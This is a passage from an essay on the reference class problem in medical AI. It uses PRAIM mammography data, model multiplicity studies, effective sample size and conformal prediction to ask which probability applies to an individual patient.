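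Collecting those statistics would help this woman, but she may also have dense breasts and a sister with breast cancer, and each added fact makes the group smaller, until it contains only her. In a group of 1,000 where 300 have a disease, the rate is 30% and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 27% to 33%. In a group of ten where three have it, the rate is the same, but the interval runs from about 7% to 65%. Under Reichenbach's rule, we should stop narrowing the group before the statistics become unreliable, but the rule gives no threshold for that.

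Wesley Salmon, another philosopher, proposed using the broadest *homogeneous* class, meaning one in which no further fact about its members would change the rate. Under this rule, we divide women by every fact that affects their chance of cancer and ignore facts such as eye colour, which would shrink the group without changing the rate. This is an improvement because it gives a reason to stop dividing.

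But nobody knows every fact that makes a difference. Salmon accepted that in practice a class can be homogeneous only as far as we know, so two radiologists who know different things can both follow his rule and arrive at different rates. Diagnosis is harder still because the woman either has cancer or doesn't at the time of the mammogram. Any group with a rate between 0% and 100% could therefore be divided into women who have it and women who don't, but if we knew enough to form these truly homogeneous classes, we wouldn't need the probability.

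Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects the other main theories of probability as well as those based on frequencies. Some versions escape it, but he calls them "no-theory" theories because they leave it unclear why anyone should act on a probability. For example, the problem doesn't arise if probabilities are degrees of belief that only have to be consistent with each other. But a doctor could then be 90% sure that the woman of 64 has cancer, as long as the doctor was also 10% sure that she doesn't.

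Hájek suggests that probabilities are always conditional on something. On this view, the woman has a 28% chance given that she is in her sixties and a 10% chance given that this is her first screening. These numbers don't conflict, because neither is *the* probability. He concedes that this doesn't tell her doctor which number to act on.

### What an alert meant in PRAIM

The doctor's choice is sometimes easier than these theories suggest, because the order of events can rule out some classes. PRAIM's counts for each stage of reading illustrate this.

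The software was Vara MG, made by the German company Vara, where some of the study's authors work. In Germany, two radiologists read every examination independently, and if either finds it suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall the woman. A radiologist who chose to use the AI began by reading the images without its help. If the radiologist judged them unsuspicious but the software rated them highly suspicious, the software marked the suspicious area and showed an alert, which the radiologist had to accept or reject. The software also tagged the examinations it rated least suspicious as "normal".

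| Stage | Examinations in the AI group | Cancers found | Chance of cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert shown | 2,233 | 204 | at least 9% |
| Alert accepted | 1,077 | 204 | at least 19% |
| Alert accepted, woman recalled | 541 | 204 | at least 38% |
| Tagged "normal" | 154,891 | 20 | at least 1 in 7,700 |
| Tagged "normal", sent to consensus | 8,032 | 20 | at least 1 in 400 |
| Tagged "normal", woman recalled | 1,905 | 20 | at least 1 in 95 |

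The first three rates come from the same 204 cancers, so they differ only in whom we count. When the alert appears, the radiologist has judged the images unsuspicious and hasn't yet accepted or rejected the alert. The relevant group is therefore all 2,233 alerts shown, and the chance of cancer is at least 9%. She can't use the 19% to decide whether to accept, because it applies only to alerts that a radiologist has already accepted. The 38% applies to a woman who has received a recall letter after an accepted alert, and is also the rate for the doctor about to examine her to use.

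The rates are lower bounds because the 204 includes only cancers confirmed after an accepted alert. Radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts, and any cancers in those women aren't counted, whether the other radiologist noticed them or they were found later. Nor are any cancers in the 536 women whose alerts radiologists accepted but who weren't recalled as a result. If 1% of these 1,692 women had cancer, the rate among alerts shown would be about 10%, and if 5% did, it would be about 13%. The 38% should be much closer to the true rate, since recalled women have further tests.

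This uncertainty matters to a radiologist with a decision threshold of 10%, who can't tell from "at least 9%" whether the alert alone is a good enough reason to act. With a threshold of 5%, the alert alone is enough.

Even the 9% doesn't measure how often the software is right when it rates an examination highly suspicious. The software gave that rating to 3,959 examinations in the AI group, apparently including many that radiologists had already found suspicious without help. Cancers are probably more common among the ones radiologists had found, because they include the obvious cases. A company could accurately advertise the rate for all 3,959, but that rate would probably be too high for a radiologist who has just looked at the images and seen nothing suspicious.

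The radiologist might prefer a more specific class, such as the alerts she has seen herself. But 110 radiologists shared the 2,233 alerts, so each saw an average of about 20 over 20 months, including roughly two confirmed cancers. Her own record is more relevant than the study's but far too small to rely on, which is the trade-off in Reichenbach's rule.

### What a "normal" tag meant

The tag appears in the radiologist's worklist before she has read the images, so the relevant group at first is all 154,891 tagged examinations, of which about one in 7,700 led to a cancer diagnosis. If she then sees something suspicious in the images, the relevant group becomes the 8,032 tagged examinations that at least one radiologist found suspicious enough to send to consensus, of which about one in 400 led to a cancer diagnosis. She would be wrong to dismiss her suspicion by reasoning that the tag is wrong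 only once in several thousand examinations.

The tag is still informative after a recall. Among recalled women in the AI group, about 1% of the 1,905 with a "normal" tag had cancer, compared with 17% of the other 9,698.

The true rates for the tag could be several times higher than the lower bounds. The 20 cancers include only those found at screening, and 146,859 tagged women had no consensus conference. Suppose one in 2,000 of these women were diagnosed with cancer before the next screening round, less than a third of the interval cancer rate among women not recalled in MASAI's AI arm. That would add 73 cancers to the 20 and bring the rate among tagged women to about one in 1,700.

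Radiologists may also have looked less carefully at the tagged images. They spent a median of 16 seconds on them, against 30 seconds on examinations with neither a tag nor an alert. In the control group, the software tagged 107,164 examinations without showing anyone the tags, and radiologists found 25 cancers in them, or about one in 4,300. When at least one reader in a group was using the AI, the rate was lower, at one in 7,700 tagged examinations. The difference could be due to chance or to the lack of randomisation. But if radiologists miss more cancers when they see the word "normal", fewer wrong tags will be discovered, which will make the tag look safer than it is.

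Eisemann and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the tagged examinations. The detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, compared with the 17.6% observed, and the recall rate would have been 15% lower. The average loss in detection would have been very small, but it would have fallen entirely on women like the 20 whose cancers radiologists found despite the tag. A radiologist who notices something on a tagged image has reason to think the patient is one of these women.

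### From the study to the patient

A clinician must make two inferences to use any of these rates outside the study. Fuller and Flores (2015) call them generalisation and particularisation in *The Risk GP Model*. The clinician first generalises from the people in the study to a wider population, such as all women who attend screening, and then particularises from that population to one patient.

A study's results generalise only if the study represents the wider population. MASAI and PRAIM both tested AI in European breast screening, yet the predictive value of a recall with AI was 30.5% in MASAI and 18% in PRAIM. Swedish radiologists recalled about 2% of the women in the AI arm, while German radiologists recalled about 4%, so we would expect a smaller share of the German recalls to be correct. A recalled German woman who took her chance of cancer from the Swedish trial would overestimate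 it considerably. PRAIM's AI group also included 152,970 women for whom only one of the two radiologists used the AI, so its results may not apply to a clinic where both always use it.

PRAIM's 18% comes from the adjusted analysis, which weights examinations differently to make the AI and control groups comparable. In the raw counts, 1,679 of 11,603 recalled women in the AI group had cancer (14.5%), compared with 1,202 of 7,727 in the control group (15.6%). Recalls were therefore slightly less accurate with AI before adjustment but more accurate after it (17.9% against 14.9%). The adjusted figures are the right ones for judging whether AI helps. But for a recalled woman who wants to know how many women in her position had cancer, the 14.5% is more relevant, because the 17.9% describes a reweighted population. The same caution applies to the subgroup percentages for the woman of 64.

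Particularisation also makes assumptions, including that the patient belongs to the group, which isn't always certain. In a medical version of Fuller and Flores's example with coloured balls, if a doctor is only 50% sure that a patient belongs to a group with a 50% rate of disease, and nobody outside the group has the disease, the patient's probability of having it is 25%.

The other assumption is that every member of the group was equally likely to be the patient in question. If two people in a group of 100 will have a heart attack and everyone is equally likely to come to the clinic, the patient who comes has a 2% chance of being one of the two. If one of the two is ten times as likely to come as anyone else, the chance is about 10%. Fuller and Flores point out that this happens in practice, since people with vague chest symptoms are more likely to have their heart risk assessed. Something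 similar may happen when a radiologist looks up an alert's predictive value. She probably does this for an alert that bothers her rather than a random one, and such alerts may be right more often than the rest.

Fuller and Flores recommend using the narrowest informative class for which one can form a reasonable judgement. A patient in a high-risk group who also reports crushing chest pain should be classed as a patient with crushing chest pain. They don't claim to have solved the problem, and they would like doctors to also use other kinds of prediction, such as reasoning about a disease's mechanism.

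### Whether it helps to call the probability a degree of belief

Doctors often tell patients that a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, will cut "your risk" of a heart attack from, say, 3% to 2%. Fuller (2020), in *Epidemiological Evidence*, asks what such a number describes. In his view, evidence-based medicine treats it as a *propensity*, a physical tendency of the patient. A die with 100 faces, three of them grey, has a 3% propensity to land on grey, which we can learn by examining the die. But researchers estimate a patient's risk by counting what happened to other people, not by examining the patient. This is more like drawing a ball from an urn that contains three grey balls in every 100. The ball drawn is already either grey or not, and the 3% is the proportion of grey balls in the urn.

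Fuller concludes that the 3% is better understood as a *credence*, or degree of belief. It is how confident someone who knows only the population figures should be that this patient will have a heart attack. This interpretation suits screening especially well. The 64-year-old woman either has cancer or doesn't, so neither 28% nor 10% can describe a tendency in her body to have it. Each describes how confident someone who knows only certain facts about her should be that she has cancer.

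Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replies that this still leaves the doctor to decide what to do with two conflicting rates, because a rational credence has to take account of everything she knows. His example is a patient who takes two drugs. We may know what each drug does separately, but their effects could add up, cancel out or cause harm in combination. If nobody knows how the drugs interact, he thinks no credence would be rational. He also appeals to Hájek's dilemma. If credences only have to be consistent, someone could rationally be 99% sure that the sun will explode tomorrow. If evidence also has to constrain them, we still have to decide which evidence to use.

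Fuller had partly anticipated this. He admits that part of the problem "remains unresolved", because the credence reflects a fact about the population, not the person. In a footnote, he suggests starting from the population's rate and updating it on any independent evidence.

We can try this with the 64-year-old woman, starting from the 18% for all recalled women in the AI group. The figure is 28% for women in their sixties, which multiplies the odds of cancer by about 1.8, and 10% for women at their first screening, which multiplies the odds by about 0.5. Applying both gives 16%, but this is correct only if age and earlier screening provide independent evidence, and they probably don't. Most women in their sixties have been screened before, which may be part of the reason recalls in that age group are more often right. If it is the whole reason, age makes no difference for a woman at her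 first screening, and her chance of cancer is 10%.

So Fuller's updating works only with an assumption about how the two facts are related, which supports Devanesan. Devanesan suggests using group rates to build a causal model of how the relevant factors produce the outcome, then inferring the patient's probability from that model. Here the model would have to separate the effect of age on cancer from the effect of earlier images on false alarms. UC Irvine's *Epidemiological Medicine* (2026) describes a book in which Fuller returns to the use of population results in individual care, which he still regards as a puzzle that needs philosophical analysis.

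Devanesan's claim that there may be no rational credence is too strict, though, for someone who has to act.

A doctor can at least say that this woman's chance is probably between 10% and 16%. If the doctor's threshold for ordering a biopsy is 5%, both figures are above it, so the doctor doesn't need to settle which class is right. The choice of class affects the decision only when the plausible rates fall on different sides of the threshold.

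### Whether deep networks solve the problem

Software that takes in an image and returns a rating might seem to make choosing a reference class unnecessary, because nobody selects one for the program. The philosopher Oliver Buchholz argues that deep neural networks, which pass data through many layers of simple units, can overcome the reference class problem in some situations.

Buchholz treats each feature in the data, such as the brightness of one pixel, as a condition for belonging to a class. Older statistical methods then face a version of Reichenbach's trade-off. A model with many features and few training cases tends to *overfit*, meaning it fits the accidents of those cases and predicts new ones badly. A model with few features avoids this but leaves out relevant information. Some deep networks do better than the trade-off suggests. They fit their training cases perfectly and still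 predict new cases well, even with more features than cases.

One explanation is that the usual training procedure favours simple solutions that give irrelevant features little or no weight. If so, the network starts with the narrowest class the data allow and keeps only the features that help it predict. This comes close to finding Salmon's homogeneous class.

Buchholz limits the claim to cases where training finds a good solution on a large dataset with many features. Slight changes to an image can also fool some networks. The argument is about predicting accurately, not about assigning a probability to a person.

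This last limit matters most in the clinic. A network may weigh the pixels of a mammogram better than any statistician could, but a radiologist who sees its alert still has to ask how often such alerts are right. The alert puts the woman in a new group, and PRAIM's figures of 9%, 19% and 38% show that the group's rate depends on what else has happened to her. Aaron Roth and Alexander Tolbert argue that the problem shrinks when a model makes predictions about many people, but accept that it remains for any one person.

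### The same difficulty for reliabilism

Reliabilists ask whether a reliable process produced a belief, so they need a reference class for the process, even if they may seem not to need one for the patient. Suppose someone looks out of a window and believes that there is a maple tree outside. Her process could be described as using her eyesight, as identifying a tree by its leaves, or as looking through glass on a sunny afternoon. These are different types of process, and they differ in how often they lead to true beliefs. The problem of deciding which type matters is called the *generality problem*. In 1998 the philosophers Earl Conee and Richard Feldman argued that reliabilism has no definite content until reliabilists specify which type has to be reliable.

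Anna's doctor faces the same problem. Trusting the tool's all-clears is right nearly 99% of the time, but trusting its all-clears for patients on steroids is right only half the time. He formed his belief that she has no infection by a process of both types, so we can't yet tell from reliabilism whether it is justified. Conee and Feldman think a solution must give plausible verdicts, stay true to the spirit of reliabilism, and choose the type on principle rather than for the answer it gives.

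Juan Comesaña replies that the type depends on the evidence the person bases the belief on. If Anna's doctor relies only on the all-clear, the relevant figure is 99%. That answer is definite, but it seems to reward him for ignoring the steroids if he knows about them. Goldman's 1979 theory can deal with this, because under it a belief isn't justified if the person had another reliable process available that would have led him not to hold it. The doctor could have taken the steroids into account, so his belief isn't justified. But to apply this rule, we need to know how the tool performs in patients on steroids, and clinicians often lack that sort of figure.

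James Beebe's solution resembles Salmon's. He starts with a broad type of process, divides it by every factor that changes the share of true beliefs, and stops when no such factor is left. Dutant and Olsson (2013), in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*, argue that this either gives no definite answer or makes reliability the same thing as truth. For example, we could divide the clinic's 820 all-clears into 810 for uninfected patients and ten for infected ones. Every belief in the first group is true and every belief in the second is false, so a belief would count as justified exactly when it was true. To exclude such divisions, we would need a further rule about which factors are allowed.

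Some philosophers answer that every theory of justification has this problem, much as Hájek says every theory of probability does. They may be right, since anyone who appeals to a track record has to say which record. But that only defends reliabilism against its rivals, and doesn't help Anna's doctor decide which group's error rate applies to her.

Even if we agree on the type of process, AI makes it hard to decide which inputs to count when measuring reliability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) distinguishes global reliability, across all or many uses of a process, from local reliability, in situations linked to the one at hand. In *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, the philosopher Stefan Buijsman considers a user who forms beliefs from the output of an AI system that is reliable over a substantial range of inputs but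 not all possible ones. A mammography program, for example, might do well on mammograms from the machines used to test it but return nonsense for a chest X-ray. If we count all possible inputs, the program is unreliable, and a radiologist would never be justified in believing it, even about an ordinary mammogram.

Buijsman argues that the existing solutions to the generality problem don't allow a narrower description of the process, such as "believing the program about an ordinary mammogram". On Comesaña's solution, for example, a user who sees only the output has the same kind of evidence whatever the input was. Buijsman therefore wants to measure reliability over a smaller range of inputs, but finds it hard to say which inputs to include. He considers "normal circumstances" too vague a restriction for AI, and also argues against counting only the inputs that the system could easily have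 received.

A practical candidate in medicine is the range of patients and equipment on which researchers have tested the tool. For PRAIM, that would be women aged 50 to 69 without symptoms, examined on machines from five manufacturers. A radiologist has good reason not to apply PRAIM's figures to a 35-year-old woman with a lump. But the 64-year-old woman at her first screening is well within the range, and so are the groups with rates of 28% and 10%.

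## How much equally accurate models disagree about one patient

If the hospital had bought a different program with an equally good record, that program might have given the 64-year-old woman an all-clear instead of a flag. *Model multiplicity* means that several models have equal overall accuracy but disagree about particular patients. Because of it, whether a doctor recalls her could depend on the hospital's choice of supplier, which has nothing to do with her health.

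### The ovarian cancer experiment

In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) measured how large such disagreements can be. They studied models that estimate the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, which helps doctors decide whether to refer the patient to a specialist cancer surgeon. They set aside 100 patients from Leuven, Belgium, built thousands of models from other patients' data, and applied each model to all 100.

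Three kinds of uncertainty can lead models to give one patient different risks. *Estimation uncertainty* comes from the limited size of the training sample, since the same method would produce a slightly different model from another sample of the same population. *Model uncertainty* comes from developers' choices, such as whether to use logistic regression (a standard statistical formula) or a random forest (which averages many decision trees). *Applicability uncertainty* comes from differences between hospitals in how they measure things and which patients they treat. Even the best possible model would leave some randomness, because two patients with identical data can have different outcomes.

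The researchers' preferred model used six facts about a patient, including age, the size of the tumour and the level of CA125, a protein in the blood. They tried 33 ways of building the model, six ways of preparing the data and three hospitals as the source of training patients (Leuven, Rome and Malmö), which makes 594 combinations. For each combination they drew 100 training samples, giving 59,400 models. They did this with samples of 400, 2,000 and 10,000 patients.

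In the table, discrimination is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with cancer than to one without. The 95% range is the width of the middle 95% of the risks that the models gave one patient, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column gives the average share of models that put a patient on the opposite side of a 10% risk threshold from most models. This threshold is common for ovarian tumours.

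| Training patients | What varied | Mean discrimination | Mean 95% range | Models contradicting the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | Sample only | 0.92 | 0.22 | 6% |
| 400 | Everything | 0.92 | 0.46 | 12% |
| 10,000 | Sample only | 0.93 | 0.04 | 1% |
| 10,000 | Everything | 0.93 | 0.39 | 11% |

More training data almost removed the disagreement due to sampling but hardly reduced disagreement from other sources. With 10,000 training patients, the models' estimates still spanned 39 percentage points for an average patient and nearly the whole scale for one patient. If, on average across patients, 11% of models differ from the majority, two models picked at random will lead to different decisions for between 11 and 20 of every 100 patients.

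Models from the three hospitals disagree partly because their data have different base rates. Half of the tumours in the Rome data were malignant, compared with 37% in Leuven and 23% in Malmö. When the researchers used large samples and changed only the hospital, the three logistic regression models would have given conflicting decisions for about a quarter of the patients.

The experiment is limited by its use of synthetic training data, which software generated to resemble the real patients because no hospital had 10,000 of them. When the researchers repeated the experiment with samples of 400 real patients, the results were almost the same (a mean range of 0.46, with 11% of models contradicting the majority). Another limit is that malignancy was common, affecting 49 of the 100 test patients. Where a disease is rare, as in breast screening, the ranges would be narrower, though decisions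 could still change for patients near the threshold. Barreñada and colleagues think they have probably underestimated the uncertainty, partly because every model used the same six facts.

In another respect they may have overestimated the disagreement. Discrimination averaged 0.93 but ranged from 0.83 to 0.98, and some models were so poorly calibrated that using them would have been worse than using none. One method for filling in missing CA125 values relied on the patient's diagnosis, which a doctor using the model wouldn't yet know. Some of the disagreement is therefore between good models and bad ones. But that can't explain all of it, since *Multiclass risk models for ovarian malignancy* reports that the choice of algorithm affected individual predictions even when discrimination, calibration and clinical usefulness were similar.

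Studies that vary only the training sample can make a model look more dependable than it is. *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness* describes refitting one model 500 times to data on 40,830 heart attack patients. A patient's predicted risk of death typically changed by only 0.3 percentage points. This suggests the sample was large enough, but all 500 models used the same method and data source. With small samples, predictions can vary widely even when only the training sample changes. *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm* reports that in a model trained on 456 people, the plausible risks for some patients ranged from about 0 to 1, although the model's calibration curves looked quite stable.

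### Whether the benefit to the population is enough

Barreñada and colleagues argue that a model's usefulness at the population level is enough to justify using it to guide decisions, even though an equally useful model might recommend the opposite for the same patient. They want doctors to tell patients about the uncertainty and to let the model "inform, not dictate" care.

This is the policy defence of the validation view again. It supports using a good model rather than none, but it is a less convincing reason to ignore a second model. Suppose two models each detect 90 of 100 cancers, and 85 of those cancers are detected by both. A hospital that uses either model alone misses ten cancers. If it investigates every patient flagged by either model, it misses only five but has more false alarms. A hospital that can run both models can easily use disagreements between them to identify patients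 who need another look.

### How outcomes can refute one of two models

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, accept that one patient may have several defensible probabilities. They argue that two models cannot disagree substantially about many patients and still be equally well supported by the evidence, because the disagreement identifies the patients on whom to test them.

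Suppose one model gives each of 200 patients a 30% risk of a disease, and a second model gives each of the same patients a 10% risk. The first model predicts 60 cases and the second predicts 20. Doctors later find the disease in 24 patients, or 12%. Allowing for chance in a group this size, the underlying rate could be anything from about 8% to 17%, which is compatible with the second model but not the first.

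The developers can now subtract 18 percentage points from the first model's predictions for this group, which lowers the predicted risk to 12% and leaves the models two points apart instead of 20. The correction also makes the first model more accurate for these patients. Its *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for disease, 0 for no disease), falls from 0.138 to 0.106. No disease rate in this group could have matched both models' original predictions. If 40 of the 200 patients had been ill, for example, both models would have been wrong by ten points.

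The general procedure, which Roth developed with Tolbert and Scott Weinstein, goes like this:

1. Choose a tolerance, such as five percentage points, and find every patient for whom the two models differ by more than that.
2. Separate the patients to whom the first model gives the higher risk from those to whom the second does, so that opposite errors can't cancel out.
3. In the larger group, compare each model's average prediction with the observed rate. The two averages are more than five points apart, so at least one of them is more than 2.5 points from the truth.
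4. Correct that model's predictions for the group, which lowers its Brier score.
5. Repeat until the models differ by more than five points for at most 5% of patients.

The process has to end, because each correction lowers a Brier score by at least a certain amount and the score can't fall below zero. For models with an initial Brier score of 0.1 or less, Roth and Tolbert estimate that the process requires up to about 34,000 patients with known outcomes, ignoring constant factors. The number doesn't depend on how complicated the models are or how much information they use about each patient.

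Multicalibration, a related idea, applies directly to the woman who belongs to two groups with different cancer rates. A model is *multicalibrated* for a list of groups if its average prediction in every group matches the observed rate within a chosen tolerance, even where the groups overlap. A multicalibrated model of recalled women in PRAIM would give an average risk of about 28% to women in their sixties and about 10% to women at their first screening. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues showed in 2018 that developers can always build such a model if the groups are large enough, by repeatedly finding a group for which the predictions are wrong and correcting them. Roth and Tolbert in effect add to the list the groups on which two models disagree.

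They also reject Oliver Buchholz's suggestion that deep neural networks can overcome the reference class problem. They see strong evidence against it in the fact that equally accurate networks often give different predictions for the same person. This seems right, because if a network had found the one correct class for each patient, any network that disagreed with it would be less accurate.

### Why one patient's probability remains unsettled

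After the correction, the two models nearly agree about the 200 patients, but 12% may still be the wrong figure for any one of them. Suppose an unmeasured blood marker divides them into 100 patients with a 22% rate of disease and 100 with a 2% rate, which still makes 24 cases. The corrected model would match the group's rate exactly, but its figure for each patient would be ten points away from the one doctors would give if they measured the marker. The other model, which gives everyone 10%, would be 12 points too low for the first 100 patients and eight points too high for the rest.

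If the models disagree about only one patient, the method can't resolve the disagreement. Suppose one model gives her a 30% risk and the other 10%, and she turns out to be healthy. Both models rated that outcome as more likely, so it refutes neither. Even after the method has finished, the models may still disagree about up to 5% of patients, who may include her.

Agreement to within five percentage points may not be close enough for a decision either. With a treatment threshold of 10%, predictions of 8% and 12% lead to different decisions. In breast screening, where under 1% of women have cancer, two models would count as agreeing if one gave every woman a 0.7% risk and the other gave every woman 5%. By the same formula, narrowing the tolerance to half a percentage point requires about 3,000 times as much data.

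These requirements are hard to meet in medicine. Leuven's dataset had 1,122 patients from 16 years of operations, far fewer than 34,000. That was enough to detect a gross error, such as a model from Rome that overestimated everyone's risk, but not to settle finer disagreements. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) tested the procedure on five datasets covering subjects such as income, crime and credit, none of them clinical. It argues that the type of data doesn't matter because the procedure uses only predictions. This is mathematically sound, but it doesn't help a hospital that has too few outcomes.

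### The number of patients behind a prediction

If a patient's probability can't be determined, the software could still show how uncertain its estimate is. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* recommends this because a single figure hides other plausible values. *Effective sample size* (2023) proposes expressing the uncertainty as something close to a "number of patients like you".

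Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions*, extended the idea to machine learning. They ask how many patients exactly like this one we would have to observe to estimate her risk as precisely as the model does. For a predicted risk *p*, the answer is

effective sample size = *p*(1 − *p*) / variance of the prediction

The variance measures how much the prediction changes when developers refit the model to new samples. For example, if a patient's predicted risk is 20% and typically varies by four percentage points, her effective sample size is 0.16/0.0016, or 100. If the risk varies by 20 points, her effective sample size is only four.

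The researchers trained five types of model on 23,034 American heart attack patients to predict death within 30 days. They then refitted each model 200 times to simulated data. When tested on 17,796 patients from other countries, all five types had a discrimination of 0.82 or 0.83.

| Type of model | Median effective sample size | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2,532 | 12 |
| Elastic net (a penalised regression) | 1,930 | 59 |
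| XGBoost (successive decision trees) | 353 | 3 |
| Neural network | 193 | 2 |
| Random forest | 4 | 1 |

A hospital choosing a model by discrimination alone would have had no reason to avoid the random forest, yet half of the forest's predictions were no more precise than a rate observed in four people. The models also gave substantially different risk estimates for many of the same patients.

As a starting point, Barreñada and colleagues suggest that a model should *abstain*, giving no prediction, when the effective sample size is below ten. Under that rule, the logistic regression would have abstained for none of the patients in this dataset, and the random forest for more than three quarters of them. So the rule can identify an unstable type of model as well as unusual patients.

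But a large effective sample size doesn't show that a prediction is right. It reflects only estimation uncertainty and assumes that the model is correct, so it misses most of the disagreement in the ovarian cancer experiment. For some patients at very low risk, the logistic regression had an effective sample size above 60,000, more than twice the number of people in the training data. Who counts as similar also depends on the model. Thomassen and colleagues imagine a patient who hears that her prediction is effectively based on a certain number of people of similar age and health, and who then asks whether any of them were women.

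### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* turns a model's prediction into a range of outcomes, or a set of possible diagnoses, that contains the truth with a chosen probability. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor who tells a patient how far a drug will lower her blood pressure. With a target of 90%, the most common version works as follows:

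1. Developers train the model on some patients and keep others, say 99, for calibration.
2. For each of the 99, they measure how far the prediction was from the actual change in blood pressure.
3. They put the 99 errors in order of size and take the 90th, which might be 8 mmHg.
4. The range for a new patient is the model's prediction plus or minus 8 mmHg.

If the new patient comes from the same population, her error is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th in size. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, and so within the range. This holds for any model, although a bad model produces wide ranges. It assumes only *exchangeability*, which means roughly that the new patient could just as well have been one of the calibration patients. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the method returns "disease", "no disease" or both, and "both" means that the prediction is too uncertain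 to rule out either.

*Coverage* is the probability that the range or set contains the truth, and the guarantee is for average coverage across patients. If 5% of patients are under 25, a 95% guarantee can hold even if the range is wrong for all of them, as long as it is right for everyone else. Barber and colleagues write that a patient "is not comforted" by knowing that someone else's accurate prediction makes up for her inaccurate one. In breast screening, declaring every woman cancer-free would give 99% coverage overall but 0% among women with cancer.

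Coverage also differs from predictive value. Suppose a tool with 90% coverage returns "both" for 600 of 1,000 patients. Those 600 sets can't be wrong, so all 100 of the permitted errors may be among the other 400 patients. A definite answer from this tool would then be right only 75% of the time.

*A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) adds that the guarantee is also an average over possible sets of calibration patients. One hospital has only one such set, which may give it lower coverage than the target. With 99 calibration patients and a target of 90%, its actual coverage will usually be between about 83% and 95%.

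### Why no method can guarantee coverage for every patient

It would be better to have 90% coverage for each patient, given her age, symptoms and everything else the model uses. Vladimir Vovk, and later Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about how patients' characteristics relate to their outcomes. If characteristics such as blood pressure vary continuously, practically no two patients are exactly alike, so the data can't rule out that people exactly like this patient respond quite differently from people who differ from her only slightly. A method that guaranteed 90% coverage even in that case would give ranges of infinite average length.

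Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee would help, such as 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. A crude way to achieve this is to use ranges with 99.5% coverage overall. Among 1,000 patients, about five ranges will then be wrong, and even if all five belong to the same group of 100, coverage in that group is still 95%. But ranges this cautious are usually much too wide to be useful, and the paper's main theorem shows that no other method can do essentially better. For groups as small as 1% of patients, overall coverage would have to be 99.95%, and the method described above would need at least 1,999 calibration patients to give a finite range.

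The theorem applies to every possible group, including arbitrary collections of people with nothing in common. If developers name a limited number of groups in advance, they can calibrate the ranges for each one. *Conformal Risk Prediction for Non-Alcoholic Fatty Liver Disease Using Gradient Boosting* (2026) cites work on skin images in which this maintained coverage across demographic groups. The approach is sensible, but someone has to choose the groups, so the reference class problem still applies. For example, the doctor of a 64-year-old woman at her first screening could have one range calibrated on women in their sixties and another on first screenings.

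### What happens when patients come from another hospital

Clinical tests suggest that exchangeability is the weak point in practice. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested models of chronic kidney disease on patients in MIMIC, an American hospital database, after calibrating them on a different dataset. The target coverage was 90%, but coverage in MIMIC was only 22% to 25%. Two of the models still gave a single answer for at least 99% of the patients. About three quarters of those answers were wrong, and a doctor would have seen hardly any sign of trouble.

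The collapse in coverage is, as the researchers say, a useful warning that a model is being used outside its valid domain, but a hospital can't calculate coverage until it knows which patients have the disease. By then doctors may already have acted on the outputs.

*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) describes similar failures with images of lymph node tissue. Coverage met the target on images like those used for calibration, but not when the images came from a different source or the mix of diagnoses changed. The remedy, recalibrating on local patients, again requires known diagnoses.

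*Integrating conformal prediction with machine learning for uncertainty-aware risk stratification*, a small study of coronary artery disease, reports a more encouraging result. Patients whom the model rated as low-risk with low confidence had significantly higher event rates. If larger studies confirm this, doctors would have reason to treat a low-confidence low-risk rating differently from a high-confidence one.

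### Letting the software abstain

A tool that estimates its uncertainty about each patient could leave the uncertain cases to doctors. The software that Eisemann and colleagues studied already left some examinations with neither a tag nor an alert. Verboom and colleagues went further in a 2025 study in *Radiology*. The program's result alone would determine whether a woman was recalled if its uncertainty was low, and two radiologists would read the mammogram otherwise.

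The ASCO Post's *Hybrid AI Approach With Uncertainty Quantification for Mammography Reading* describes a test of the idea on 41,469 past examinations of 15,522 Dutch women, with 332 cancers found at screening and 34 interval cancers. *AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy* reports that radiologists would still have had to read 61.9% of the examinations, while detection and recall rates stayed comparable to those of ordinary double reading. The program was also more accurate on the examinations it classed as certain.

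The study was retrospective, so it couldn't show how radiologists would perform if they saw only the difficult examinations. In AJMC (2025), Verboom cautions that the numbers probably won't apply in other countries, especially those where a single radiologist reads each mammogram. She said "We're not there yet" in a release from RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, when asked about sending women home without a radiologist looking at their images.

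Abstention also can't catch errors the program makes with high confidence. One of the study's measures of uncertainty was the entropy of the program's average probability of malignancy for the most suspicious area of the image. Entropy is highest when that probability is 50% and low when it is near zero, so a very low probability counts as certain whether or not the woman has cancer. Healthcare in Europe shows the one cancer found at screening that the program would have missed under this measure. The patient was 52, and radiologists had recalled her after arbitration. Under the hybrid strategy, no radiologist would have read her mammogram, and she would not have been recalled.

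## Whether explanations help clinicians catch a wrong output

A program that abstains when it is uncertain will still give some wrong outputs with high confidence, and clinicians need another way to catch those. Explanations might help if they look faulty more often when the output is wrong and clinicians notice the faults.

### When an explanation is evidence of an error

Suppose 200 of a tool's 1,000 outputs are wrong. A clinician reads every explanation and judges whether it looks faulty, for instance because it cites something that isn't in the image. The explanations look faulty for 60% of the wrong outputs and 20% of the right ones.

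| | Output wrong | Output right | Chance that the output is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation looks faulty | 120 | 160 | 43% |
| Explanation looks sound | 80 | 640 | 11% |
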